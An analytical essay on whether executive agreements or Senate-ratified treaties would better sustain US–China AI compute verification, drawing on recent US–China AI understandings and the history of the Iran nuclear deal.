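# Executive agreements versus ratified treaties as a basis for durable AI verification

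## US–China understandings on AI and the legal forms available

Compute verification is a proposed way for countries to monitor each other's artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Under such an arrangement, the United States and China would use chip records, inspections or devices in the hardware to check that each was using its AI computing power as agreed.

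Verification of a US–China agreement on AI would have to continue for years, through changes of leader in both countries. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because an American president can make international commitments in several forms, from a treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate to a non-binding statement. People who favour the Senate route usually argue that treaties last longer, a claim worth testing because the record of the past few decades is mixed. An arrangement is durable here if it stays in force, and its inspections continue, after the leaders who made it have left office.

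Washington and Beijing reached three short understandings on AI between November 2024 and November 2026, but they have no agreement on computing power.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own published summary of the meeting. Neither government explained what human control would require. For example, they did not say whether a human keeps control if an AI system reads the radar data, reports an attack and recommends a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide approves it. The two leaders also set up no way of checking compliance, which would have meant opening up the command systems that nuclear powers guard more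 closely than almost anything else.

Talks resumed under President Donald Trump, this time linked to trade. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and officials planned a meeting for September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The meeting took place within a round of trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted it as part of the "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This may matter because a dialogue held within trade talks can stop when they do, and the two leaders extended their trade truce that month by only two months.

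A few days after the trade round, Xi came to Washington on a state visit. The two governments ended the visit by announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

This time both governments published texts. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's State Council issued its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are nearly parallel. The Americans wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese wrote "AI". The Americans promised the next session "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported the White House's announcement that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, yet the Chinese passage does not use it. Either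 the two governments had no single agreed text behind their announcements, or neither felt obliged to reproduce it. These differences would not stop a hotline from working, but negotiators of a binding agreement settle what to call the technology before anyone signs.

A larger gap is that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would call for a message or what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats, but the published wording contains no such threshold. By contrast, the short, binding agreement on nuclear accidents that the Nixon administration made with the Soviet Union in 1971 obliges each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental,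 unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments could have set up the September 2026 channel in the same way if they had wanted to.

Some of those involved clearly do not want much more. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quoted. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres would be a considerably larger step than adding guardrails.

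Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful about the summit, telling the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The same story, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries. Once signed, the memorandum would at least be one text that both governments had accepted.

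The November 2026 understanding is the broadest in subject and the least formal. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different rules. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" by AI, and the other bans launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but not the second, so an inspector would need to know which one the leaders meant.

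The two governments do not appear to have published any written version of this understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. The detailed account also comes from the American side. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi's remark is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is too general to confirm a specific rule about military operations.

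It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session. China had announced the month in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. Bessent said shortly before Shenzhen that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Reuters' report afterwards covered the leaders' understanding on military AI, not a working session of officials. In the newest joint step, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called a relationship of "strategic stability". That step is not specific to AI, and the plan may or may not include it.

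On the public evidence, all three understandings are political commitments, which are not binding under international law. There are no inspectors, registers or devices to check whether either side is keeping them. An agreement on computing power would require far more of both governments, and they would have to decide whether to make it legally binding.

### The four American forms

A president can make an agreement with another government in four ways.

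| Form | Approval needed in the United States | Binding under international law? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article II treaty | Consent of two thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the president | Yes | New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiation | Yes | The 1972 Interim Agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers |
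| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, on the office's own constitutional powers | Yes | The 1981 Algiers Accords with Iran, which ended the hostage crisis |
| Political commitment | None | No | The AI incident channel of September 2026 |

Article II of the Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties. After American negotiators sign a text, the president sends it to the Senate for a vote. With all 100 senators present, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent. The president then decides whether to ratify the treaty, which is the formal act by which a state accepts that a treaty binds it. The president can decline to ratify even after the Senate consents, so newspapers are wrong when they write, as they often do, that the Senate ratifies treaties. For the United States, "ratified treaty" means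 an agreement that has completed this whole procedure.

A congressional-executive agreement needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, but it also needs the approval of the House of Representatives. Congress can pass a law approving a finished text, as it did in 1993 for the North American Free Trade Agreement, or it can authorise a whole class of agreements in advance and leave the president to make them. Legislators who authorise agreements in advance don't know the terms and may be voting years before anyone has thought of the particular deal, and their successors may feel no attachment to it.

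A president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in Congress, relying on the office's constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces and the conduct of diplomacy. Jimmy Carter used one in January 1981 to free the American hostages in Tehran. The Supreme Court upheld the main orders that carried it out, partly because Congress had long accepted settlements of that kind. But a president cannot use such an agreement to spend money that Congress has not appropriated or, in general, to override a statute. An inspection system would need money, and it might well need a law requiring private companies to open their data centres.

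(Lawyers also recognise executive agreements made under the authority of an earlier Article II treaty. No existing treaty offers an obvious basis for inspecting AI chips, so that variety can stay to one side.)

Political commitments need no approval from anyone. Governments use them constantly, sometimes on major issues. Examples include the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted principles on borders and human rights in Europe, and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. A government that breaks a political commitment may damage its reputation or face retaliation, but it does not violate international law. Since 2023, the US executive branch has had to report the more significant commitments to Congress, though Congress does not vote on them.

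### Why the three binding forms are equal abroad

China would have the same legal claim against the United States under an Article II treaty, a congressional-executive agreement or a sole executive agreement. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the relevant rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". All three are treaties by that definition. The distinction between them comes from American constitutional law, and the Convention bars a state from using its internal law to justify not performing a treaty.

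International law treats the state as a single party and presumes that its head of state, head of government or foreign minister has authority to speak for it. Without this rule, foreign ministries could do little business because they would have to check the constitutional procedures of every country they dealt with, and a government that wanted to leave an agreement could claim that it had broken its own procedures when it consented. The Convention makes a narrow exception for a state whose consent manifestly violated an internal rule of fundamental importance about who can make treaties. But American presidents have made thousands of executive agreements, so a later administration would struggle to show that Beijing should have recognized another one as a violation.

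China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, although the State Department has long accepted much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

An agreement is legally binding, rather than a political commitment, if the parties intended to create legal obligations. Lawyers look for that intention in the wording and circumstances, and a document's title does not settle the question. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had bound themselves by the signed minutes of a meeting between their foreign ministers, although Bahrain's minister protested that he had meant to sign only a political understanding.

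The AI passages in the September 2026 statements read much more naturally as a political commitment than as a binding agreement. The governments agreed to exchange views and to establish a channel, but the passages name no event that either must report and no date on which any duty begins. There is some support for a binding reading, since a treaty can consist of two related documents and both governments wrote that they "agree", a verb that State Department lawyers advise American officials to avoid in texts they do not intend as binding.

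The choice among the binding forms therefore matters mainly inside the United States. It determines who has voted for the agreement, whether Congress has committed itself to the laws and funding needed to carry it out, and perhaps how hard it would be for a later president to withdraw. China has its own approval procedures, and an agreement could be more politically secure in one country than in the other.

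### What compute verification would involve

A chip registry would come first, because without one inspectors would not know what to look for. Manufacturers would record each advanced AI chip by serial number as it left the factory, and owners would report where they kept it and when they sold or scrapped it. Inspectors could then test the register by sampling. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* chips at random, they will find at least one missing with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one chip in a hundred is missing, 300 requests give roughly a 95% chance of discovering a missing chip. The test takes little effort, but it covers only registered chips, so inspectors would also need access to the factories. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips available to them while China tried to build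 up its own supply, according to Reuters. The more chips China makes at home, the less anyone can learn from foreign suppliers' sales records.

Inspections of data centres would check what the chips are doing. Inspectors can count machines and compare a site's electricity use with the hardware its owner has declared, but it is harder to tell whether a cluster of chips is training a new model or serving an old one to customers. Under one proposal, the operator would keep tamper-proof logs of each training run, and inspectors would rerun short, randomly chosen parts of it to see whether the results match. Devices in the hardware could do some of the checking. For example, a chip might reply to coded queries from a server at a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Other devices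 might record how hard a chip was working, or limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, which would make them difficult to combine for a large training run while still allowing them to serve users. All of these measures would have to resist tampering by a state with excellent engineers, and each government would worry that the other was using its access to steal designs or military secrets.

A single inspection would verify little, because a training run can last for weeks or months and can begin the day after inspectors leave, on the same chips they saw doing permitted work. The stock of chips also changes quickly. If a country's stock doubled every year, inspectors shut out for twelve months would have only the host's word for where half the chips had been and what they had done. Hardware devices would take even longer to put in place, since designers must build them into a new generation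 of chips and then wait for the older ones to go out of service. An arrangement might therefore become fully effective only some years after signature, quite possibly under different leaders, and with each interruption inspectors would lose knowledge that they could not completely recover.

### Formal exit, suspension and secret breach

An arrangement can fail because a party openly leaves it. Most arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause that sets the grounds for leaving and the notice required, commonly three or six months. The treaty remains in force during that period, so inspections should continue, and the other side has time to prepare or bargain. A political commitment has no notice period unless the parties write one in, and even then it is not legally binding.

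Advance notice of withdrawal may be less useful in agreements on computing power than it has been in weapons treaties. A state that leaves a missile treaty often still has to build the missiles, while one that leaves a compute agreement already owns the chips and could switch them to forbidden work on the day its obligations ended. The notice period would protect the other side only if inspectors stayed until its last day.

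Suspension means stopping performance of an agreement without ending it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, for example, the treaty remained in force but inspections did not take place. International law permits suspension in some circumstances, including in response to a material breach by the other party. But a government can also stop inspections without a good legal case, by delaying visas, disputing the list of sites, or not replying. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined a call from the US defence secretary, although neither country had withdrawn from the arrangement. The AI incident channel could fail in the same way. So could a verification agreement, and a long suspension of one might do as much damage as withdrawal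 because it would leave a gap in the records.

A party can also stay in an agreement, claim to comply and cheat. The Soviet Union and the United States both ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret germ-weapons programme in violation of it, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Convention was legally binding and had the Senate's consent, but it did not provide for inspections. Cheating on a compute agreement would mean hiding a data centre, keeping chips off the register, or secretly using a permitted cluster for forbidden work.

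Legal form helps more with some of these failures than with others. It might slow a formal exit by requiring notice or by giving more people at home a say in the decision. It can do less about suspension, which depends on whether inspectors are admitted on a given day. It does very little against secret breach, where the other side has to rely on verification. One failure can also lead to another, since a government that suspects cheating and cannot settle the matter has a reason, or at least an excuse, to suspend its own performance or leave.

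## The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2026

Since 2015, governments have both openly withdrawn from and suspended commitments concerning Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. For 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67%, enough for a power station (a weapon needs about 90%), and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to give more access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In return, the other parties would lift sanctions.

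Barack Obama's administration made the deal as a political commitment, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States less than sixteen months after becoming president. The deal's American opponents disliked its terms at least as much as its form, and the two objections are hard to separate. This complicates using the deal as the obvious example for the view that only a ratified treaty lasts.

### Why Obama did not send a treaty to the Senate

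After the deal, Representative Mike Pompeo asked the State Department why the copy that Congress received had no signatures. Officials answered that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that it reflected "political commitments" (quoted in Weybrecht 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*). In the same reply, they said that to hold the deal together they were relying on extensive verification and on Iran's understanding that Washington could reimpose sanctions if Iran cheated. Both would discourage Iran from breaking the deal but would do little to keep an American president in it.

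When members of the House asked Secretary of State John Kerry in July 2015 why the deal was not a treaty, he gave a blunter reason: "because you can't pass a treaty anymore". *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* (Groves 2015) argues that this was a poor excuse for avoiding the Senate's scrutiny. *State Department indicates that the Iran deal is not legally binding*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives a constitutional motive as well, which is that a binding agreement would have needed some form of approval from the Senate or from Congress as a whole.

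Kerry was right that Obama lacked the votes for a treaty. Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats, so even with every Democrat and both independents, Obama would have needed at least 21 Republicans to reach 67 votes. In the Senate's main procedural vote on the deal that September, 42 senators, none of them Republican, supported him, 25 fewer than a treaty required. He also lacked the simple majorities needed for a congressional-executive agreement. The House rejected a bill to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162.

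Obama could give Iran sanctions relief without new legislation because existing law allowed the president to waive most of the sanctions temporarily. Weybrecht pointed out, more than two years before it happened, that a later president could use the same discretion to bring the sanctions back, since the law had not changed. Some waivers lasted 120 days and others 180, so a president could also end the relief by not renewing them.

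### How Congress reviewed the deal

On 9 March 2015, during the negotiations, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, which Cotton's office released in *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. The senators wrote that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain, perhaps for decades.

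The signatories' forecast was correct, but they were hardly neutral. Four of them (Ted Cruz, Lindsey Graham, Rand Paul and Marco Rubio) ran for president in the next election, and Rubio promised during his campaign to repudiate the deal.

Two months after the letter, Congress gave itself a formal role by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. The Senate vote was 98 to 1, with Cotton, who wanted a treaty, alone against. The statute, U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), is still in force and covers any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, "regardless of whether it is legally binding or not". The procedure runs as follows:

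1. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president sends Congress the text and all its annexes, with a report by the secretary of state on how well the United States could verify it. The secretary must assume that Iran will use any method of concealment that the agreement does not expressly prohibit.
2. Congress has 30 days to review the agreement. (It allowed itself 60 days for anything that arrived between 10 July and 7 September 2015, a period that took in its summer recess.) During the review the president may not waive statutory sanctions.
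3. Congress can approve the agreement, disapprove it or do nothing. If it does nothing, the president may start waiving sanctions when the review ends.
4. A resolution of disapproval follows the ordinary rules. In the Senate, supporters may need 60 votes to end debate before they can hold a vote, and the president can veto the result. The ban on waivers continues for 12 days after Congress passes the resolution and for another 10 after a veto, while Congress tries to find the two-thirds majorities that would override it.
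5. After the review, the president must certify every 90 days that Iran is fully carrying out the agreement and that suspending sanctions is vital to American national security. If the president does not certify, party leaders in Congress can introduce a bill to reinstate the sanctions. Simple majorities can pass it, with strict limits on debate, although the president can veto this too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015) explained that a resolution of disapproval would block American sanctions relief without cancelling the agreement. But Iran would almost certainly have abandoned the deal in response, so the practical effect would have been much the same.

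Under the Act, 34 senators, the same number that could block a treaty, could save an agreement by upholding the president's veto of a resolution of disapproval. Obama did not need to veto one in 2015 because opponents of the deal could not get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2015) recorded that all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate on 10 September, leaving them two votes short. Two more attempts failed. The last, on the day the review period ended, went 56 to 42, and Lincoln Daily News (2015) reported that Paul and Rubio missed it after a presidential debate the night before.

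The deal took effect even though most members of both houses of Congress opposed it. This lack of support made it politically as well as legally weak, and the 2016 election was only fourteen months away.

### The American exit and Iran's response

Trump had campaigned against the deal but stayed in it at first. He certified Iran's compliance in April and July 2017, as the Review Act required every 90 days, and then refused in October. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to introduce a fast-track bill reinstating the sanctions. Republicans controlled both houses, but they let the period pass without a vote. Trump had not asked for one, because he wanted Congress to pass tougher conditions that might force changes to the deal.

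Trump announced the American exit on 8 May 2018. His main complaints were that important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. The deal had no withdrawal clause, and Trump gave the other governments no notice, although companies got 90 or 180 days to wind up their business with Iran. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, except that its stock of heavy water slightly exceeded the limit twice in 2016.

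Because the deal was a political commitment, Trump was probably within his legal rights to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service (2017) had given the same view a year earlier, and FDD (2018), a think tank opposed to the deal, published House testimony containing the same argument a month after the exit.

The other participants stayed in the deal, and Iran kept observing its limits for about a year. Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), from a group that supported the deal, says that Trump left "despite Iran's compliance". Britain, France and Germany tried to keep trade with Iran going, but most large European companies stopped dealing with it because they feared losing access to the American market and banks. Iran therefore received little of what it had bargained for. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would start exceeding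 the limits. Its stock of enriched uranium passed 300 kilograms in July, and by January 2020 it no longer accepted any limit on enrichment. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60%.

Iran continued to admit the inspectors during most of this escalation. The deal's extra inspections went on until February 2021, 33 months after the United States left, though Iran had no legal obligation to allow them. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted, and its pressure was more credible because inspectors could confirm each step of the escalation.

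### The guarantee that Washington could not give

Joe Biden took office wanting to return to the deal, and talks began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran asked for a written guarantee that a later administration would not leave again, Sawt Beirut reported. A senior State Department official replied that "there is no such thing as a guarantee", since the deal was a political understanding and every participant had a sovereign right to stop taking part.

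Iran kept asking for a guarantee that the United States would not leave the deal again. In June its foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States "must give a guarantee", and a Republican senator responded that only a ratified treaty could provide one, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran wants 'guarantee' US will not leave nuclear deal again* (2021). Middle East Eye reported that the Biden administration also told Iran that such a promise would need a treaty supported by two thirds of the Senate. The Senate was then divided 50–50. Even a ratified treaty would not really have been a guarantee, because Trump had already withdrawn the United States from two ratified treaties.

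Iran had an economic reason for its demand. Sanctions relief is valuable mainly because it brings back foreign companies and banks, which plan years ahead. A manufacturer considering a factory in Iran in 2022 had to allow for a new American president taking office in January 2025 and reimposing sanctions before the factory had paid for itself. The chance of a second American exit would keep many companies away, reducing Iran's gains even while Biden kept every promise. In a speech translated by The Iran Primer, Khamenei complained that the Americans had broken the agreement once "without facing any cost for doing so".

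The negotiators looked for substitutes. Ahram Online reported that in early 2022 Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, asked for Congress and the other countries' parliaments, or at least their speakers, to declare their commitment in a political statement. Congress was unlikely to promise to uphold a deal it would not approve. American and European officials also considered having the US Treasury write letters of assurance to an agreed list of banks and companies in case sanctions returned, which could have helped with investment.

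The Arms Control Association called the guarantee one of Iran's most difficult demands. Another obstacle was the two sides' disagreement about an IAEA investigation into traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared. The talks broke down later in 2022.

### How the UN sanctions came back

One part of the settlement was legally binding. In July 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which provided for lifting the UN's own sanctions on Iran and created a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that observers disagreed about whether the resolution also made some of the deal's voluntary commitments binding. Weybrecht thought it did not oblige the United States to lift its domestic sanctions. The wording supports him, because the Council only "called upon" states to support the deal, its usual wording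 for a request.

Under the snapback procedure, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could veto that resolution. Russia and China could have vetoed a proposal for new sanctions, but they had no way to veto the return of the old ones. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025.

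The Trump administration tried to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected, most of them because the United States was no longer a participant in the deal, and the attempt failed. By leaving a political commitment, the United States had lost the ability to use a binding mechanism that its own diplomats had helped design.

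Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal and could still use its snapback provision to restore UN sanctions. They invoked it on 28 August 2025, about two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions off received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes and failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

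The clause for restoring sanctions still worked ten years after its adoption, even though Britain, France and Germany had all changed leaders. Its effect is limited because Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, reject the restored sanctions as invalid. The clause was also one-sided in practice. The other participants could punish Iran for breaking the nuclear limits, but when the United States left, Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too.

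### When each layer of inspection stopped

IAEA inspectors worked in Iran on three legal bases at once, which allows an unusually direct comparison of forms within one country.

| Layer | Legal status for Iran | What it added | When Iran curtailed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra access under the 2015 deal | Political commitment | Monitoring of centrifuge workshops and uranium ore processing; daily access to enrichment plants | February 2021, with the last cameras removed in June 2022 |
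| Additional Protocol | Signed in 2003 and never ratified; applied provisionally from January 2016 | Wider declarations, and short-notice visits to places without declared nuclear material | February 2021 |
| Safeguards agreement | Ratified and in force since 1974 | Inspection and accounting of declared nuclear material | In part from February 2021, and for the most important sites from June 2025 |

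Iran has a safeguards agreement because it belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material. The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that many countries have made with the agency to help it find undeclared nuclear work. In the 2015 deal, Iran promised to seek ratification of the Protocol from its parliament by October 2023 and to apply it provisionally until then.

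In December 2020, after assassins killed one of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, the country's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop applying the Protocol and end the extra access unless sanctions relief arrived within two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government objected to the law but carried it out. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, cameras continued to record in some workshops while Iran kept the recordings, which it would hand over if the deal was revived. The deal was never revived, and Iran removed the cameras in June 2022.

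The safeguards agreement held up better. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there for another four years. Without those visits, the IAEA could not have established that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% just before the June 2025 war. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. But Iran had already weakened the agreement by withholding early design information on new facilities and barring some of the most experienced inspectors. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

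Iran dropped the two verification layers it had not ratified and kept the one it had ratified, its safeguards agreement. This is some evidence that binding form helps, but it is not very strong, because the safeguards agreement was also the least intrusive of the three. Ending it would also have suggested that Iran was about to build a bomb, whatever legal justification Iran gave.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and it has not allowed inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that for a year and a half the agency had lacked "continuity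 of knowledge" of the enriched uranium, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where material has been. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the 2025 strikes. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location.

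Iran has not renounced the safeguards agreement. In November it told the agency that it had a "firm commitment" to resume full implementation when conditions permitted, but that discussions about monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks. In September it had called normal inspections while under attack "materially impracticable", according to PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Grossi insists that access is "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

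International law excuses a state from performing a treaty while performance is temporarily impossible. That would have been a good argument during the bombing, but it is weaker for the quieter months since. The four Western governments said that Grossi saw no technical reason why inspectors could not visit the damaged sites. Iran also cannot easily rely on American misconduct, because its safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, which took no part in the bombing. Inspectors still have no access to the sites, even though Iran may well be legally in the wrong.

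### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel began a second, longer war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Khamenei. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and mediated a memorandum of understanding, which Trump signed at Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed in Tehran on 17 June. Arms Control Today's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out the memorandum's main terms. The two countries pledged not to attack each other. Iran reaffirmed that it would never acquire nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed that Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. They allowed 60 days, extendable by consent, to negotiate a final nuclear deal.

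The United States also promised to "terminate all types of sanctions", which Trump had no power to do alone. Congress had imposed many of them by statute, and only Congress could remove those permanently. But American officials who read a draft to journalists had described waiving the sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Obama had given the same temporary relief.

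The United States and Iran disagreed almost immediately about inspections. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, told American officials that Iran would invite Grossi and let him bring American inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tehran to allow nuclear inspections by UN, US officials, Steve Witkoff says*. Two days after the signing, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman dismissed reports of an invitation, according to PressTV's *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026).

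Senators of both parties wanted to apply the Review Act. Graham and the Democrat Tim Kaine said that any nuclear deal must come to Congress, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a final deal would need a vote if it was to be "something other than a political agreement", according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). At that point both governments said the memorandum left nuclear questions for later. But the text they signed covers enriched uranium and sanctions, so the memorandum itself probably fell within the Act's definition. Trump said he would send it to Congress and told reporters "I like the idea", according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026). He abandoned the memorandum before a 30-day review could have finished.

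Fighting had resumed by the end of June, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July to discuss carrying out the memorandum. Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026) reports that after more American strikes, Trump said on 8 July that the memorandum "is over". From 11 July, American forces struck Iran on 13 consecutive nights. An Iranian official said Washington had broken the memorandum within 48 hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires*. The memorandum expired on 17 August, and Trump ruled out renewing it, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

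Nobody signed the 2015 deal, and the United States stayed in it for almost three years. Two presidents signed the 2026 memorandum, which reads more like a binding agreement, but one of them declared it over after three weeks. A truce in the middle of a war is fragile in any form, so the contrast is little evidence about whether signatures make agreements last. The memorandum does show that an agreement can fail without a change of leader, since the same administration made and dropped it.

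### Legal form or opposition to the terms

In Fox News' *‘Durable and lasting’ Iran deal would be written as a treaty*, Cotton repeats his explanation for the failure of the 2015 deal, that later presidents can reverse a president's agreement with a foreign leader. He argues that a lasting deal should go to the Senate as a treaty. The same story quotes Graham as saying there was "no way" to find 67 votes unless Iran completely dismantled its nuclear and missile programmes and stopped supporting armed groups.

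Graham's condition seriously weakens Cotton's argument. Iran had refused for years to give up enrichment, let alone its missiles, and would hardly have signed a treaty on those terms. The Senate would have rejected a treaty on Obama's terms. Obama was therefore choosing between a political commitment and no deal, so it is misleading to compare the deal's short life with that of a treaty he could not have had.

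The deal's legal form made it easy to leave. Trump needed no vote, notice period or legal justification, and the sanctions relief would have lapsed if he had simply stopped renewing it. If Congress had repealed the sanctions in 2015, he would have had to ask it for new ones or rely on emergency powers. Those powers are broad, so repeal might have delayed him rather than stopped him.

The deal was equally non-binding for all seven countries that made it, but only the United States, whose new president had campaigned against it, withdrew in 2018. Britain and France had also changed leaders since the deal was made, and neither left. The European governments had less reason to leave because they thought the deal was working, but that explanation also depends on the deal's terms rather than its legal form. Trump was willing to abandon ratified treaties too, so it is doubtful that a binding agreement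 would have kept him in.

In late 2017, Congress could have quickly reinstated the sanctions by simple majority but did not. Five months later, Trump ended the sanctions relief on his own. This is the best evidence that legal form matters, because a deal that only Congress could undo might have lasted longer. The evidence is thin, since Trump had not asked Congress for the vote and some Republicans may have been happy to leave the decision to him. It also supports a statute more than an Article II treaty, because presidents have ended such treaties without asking the Senate.

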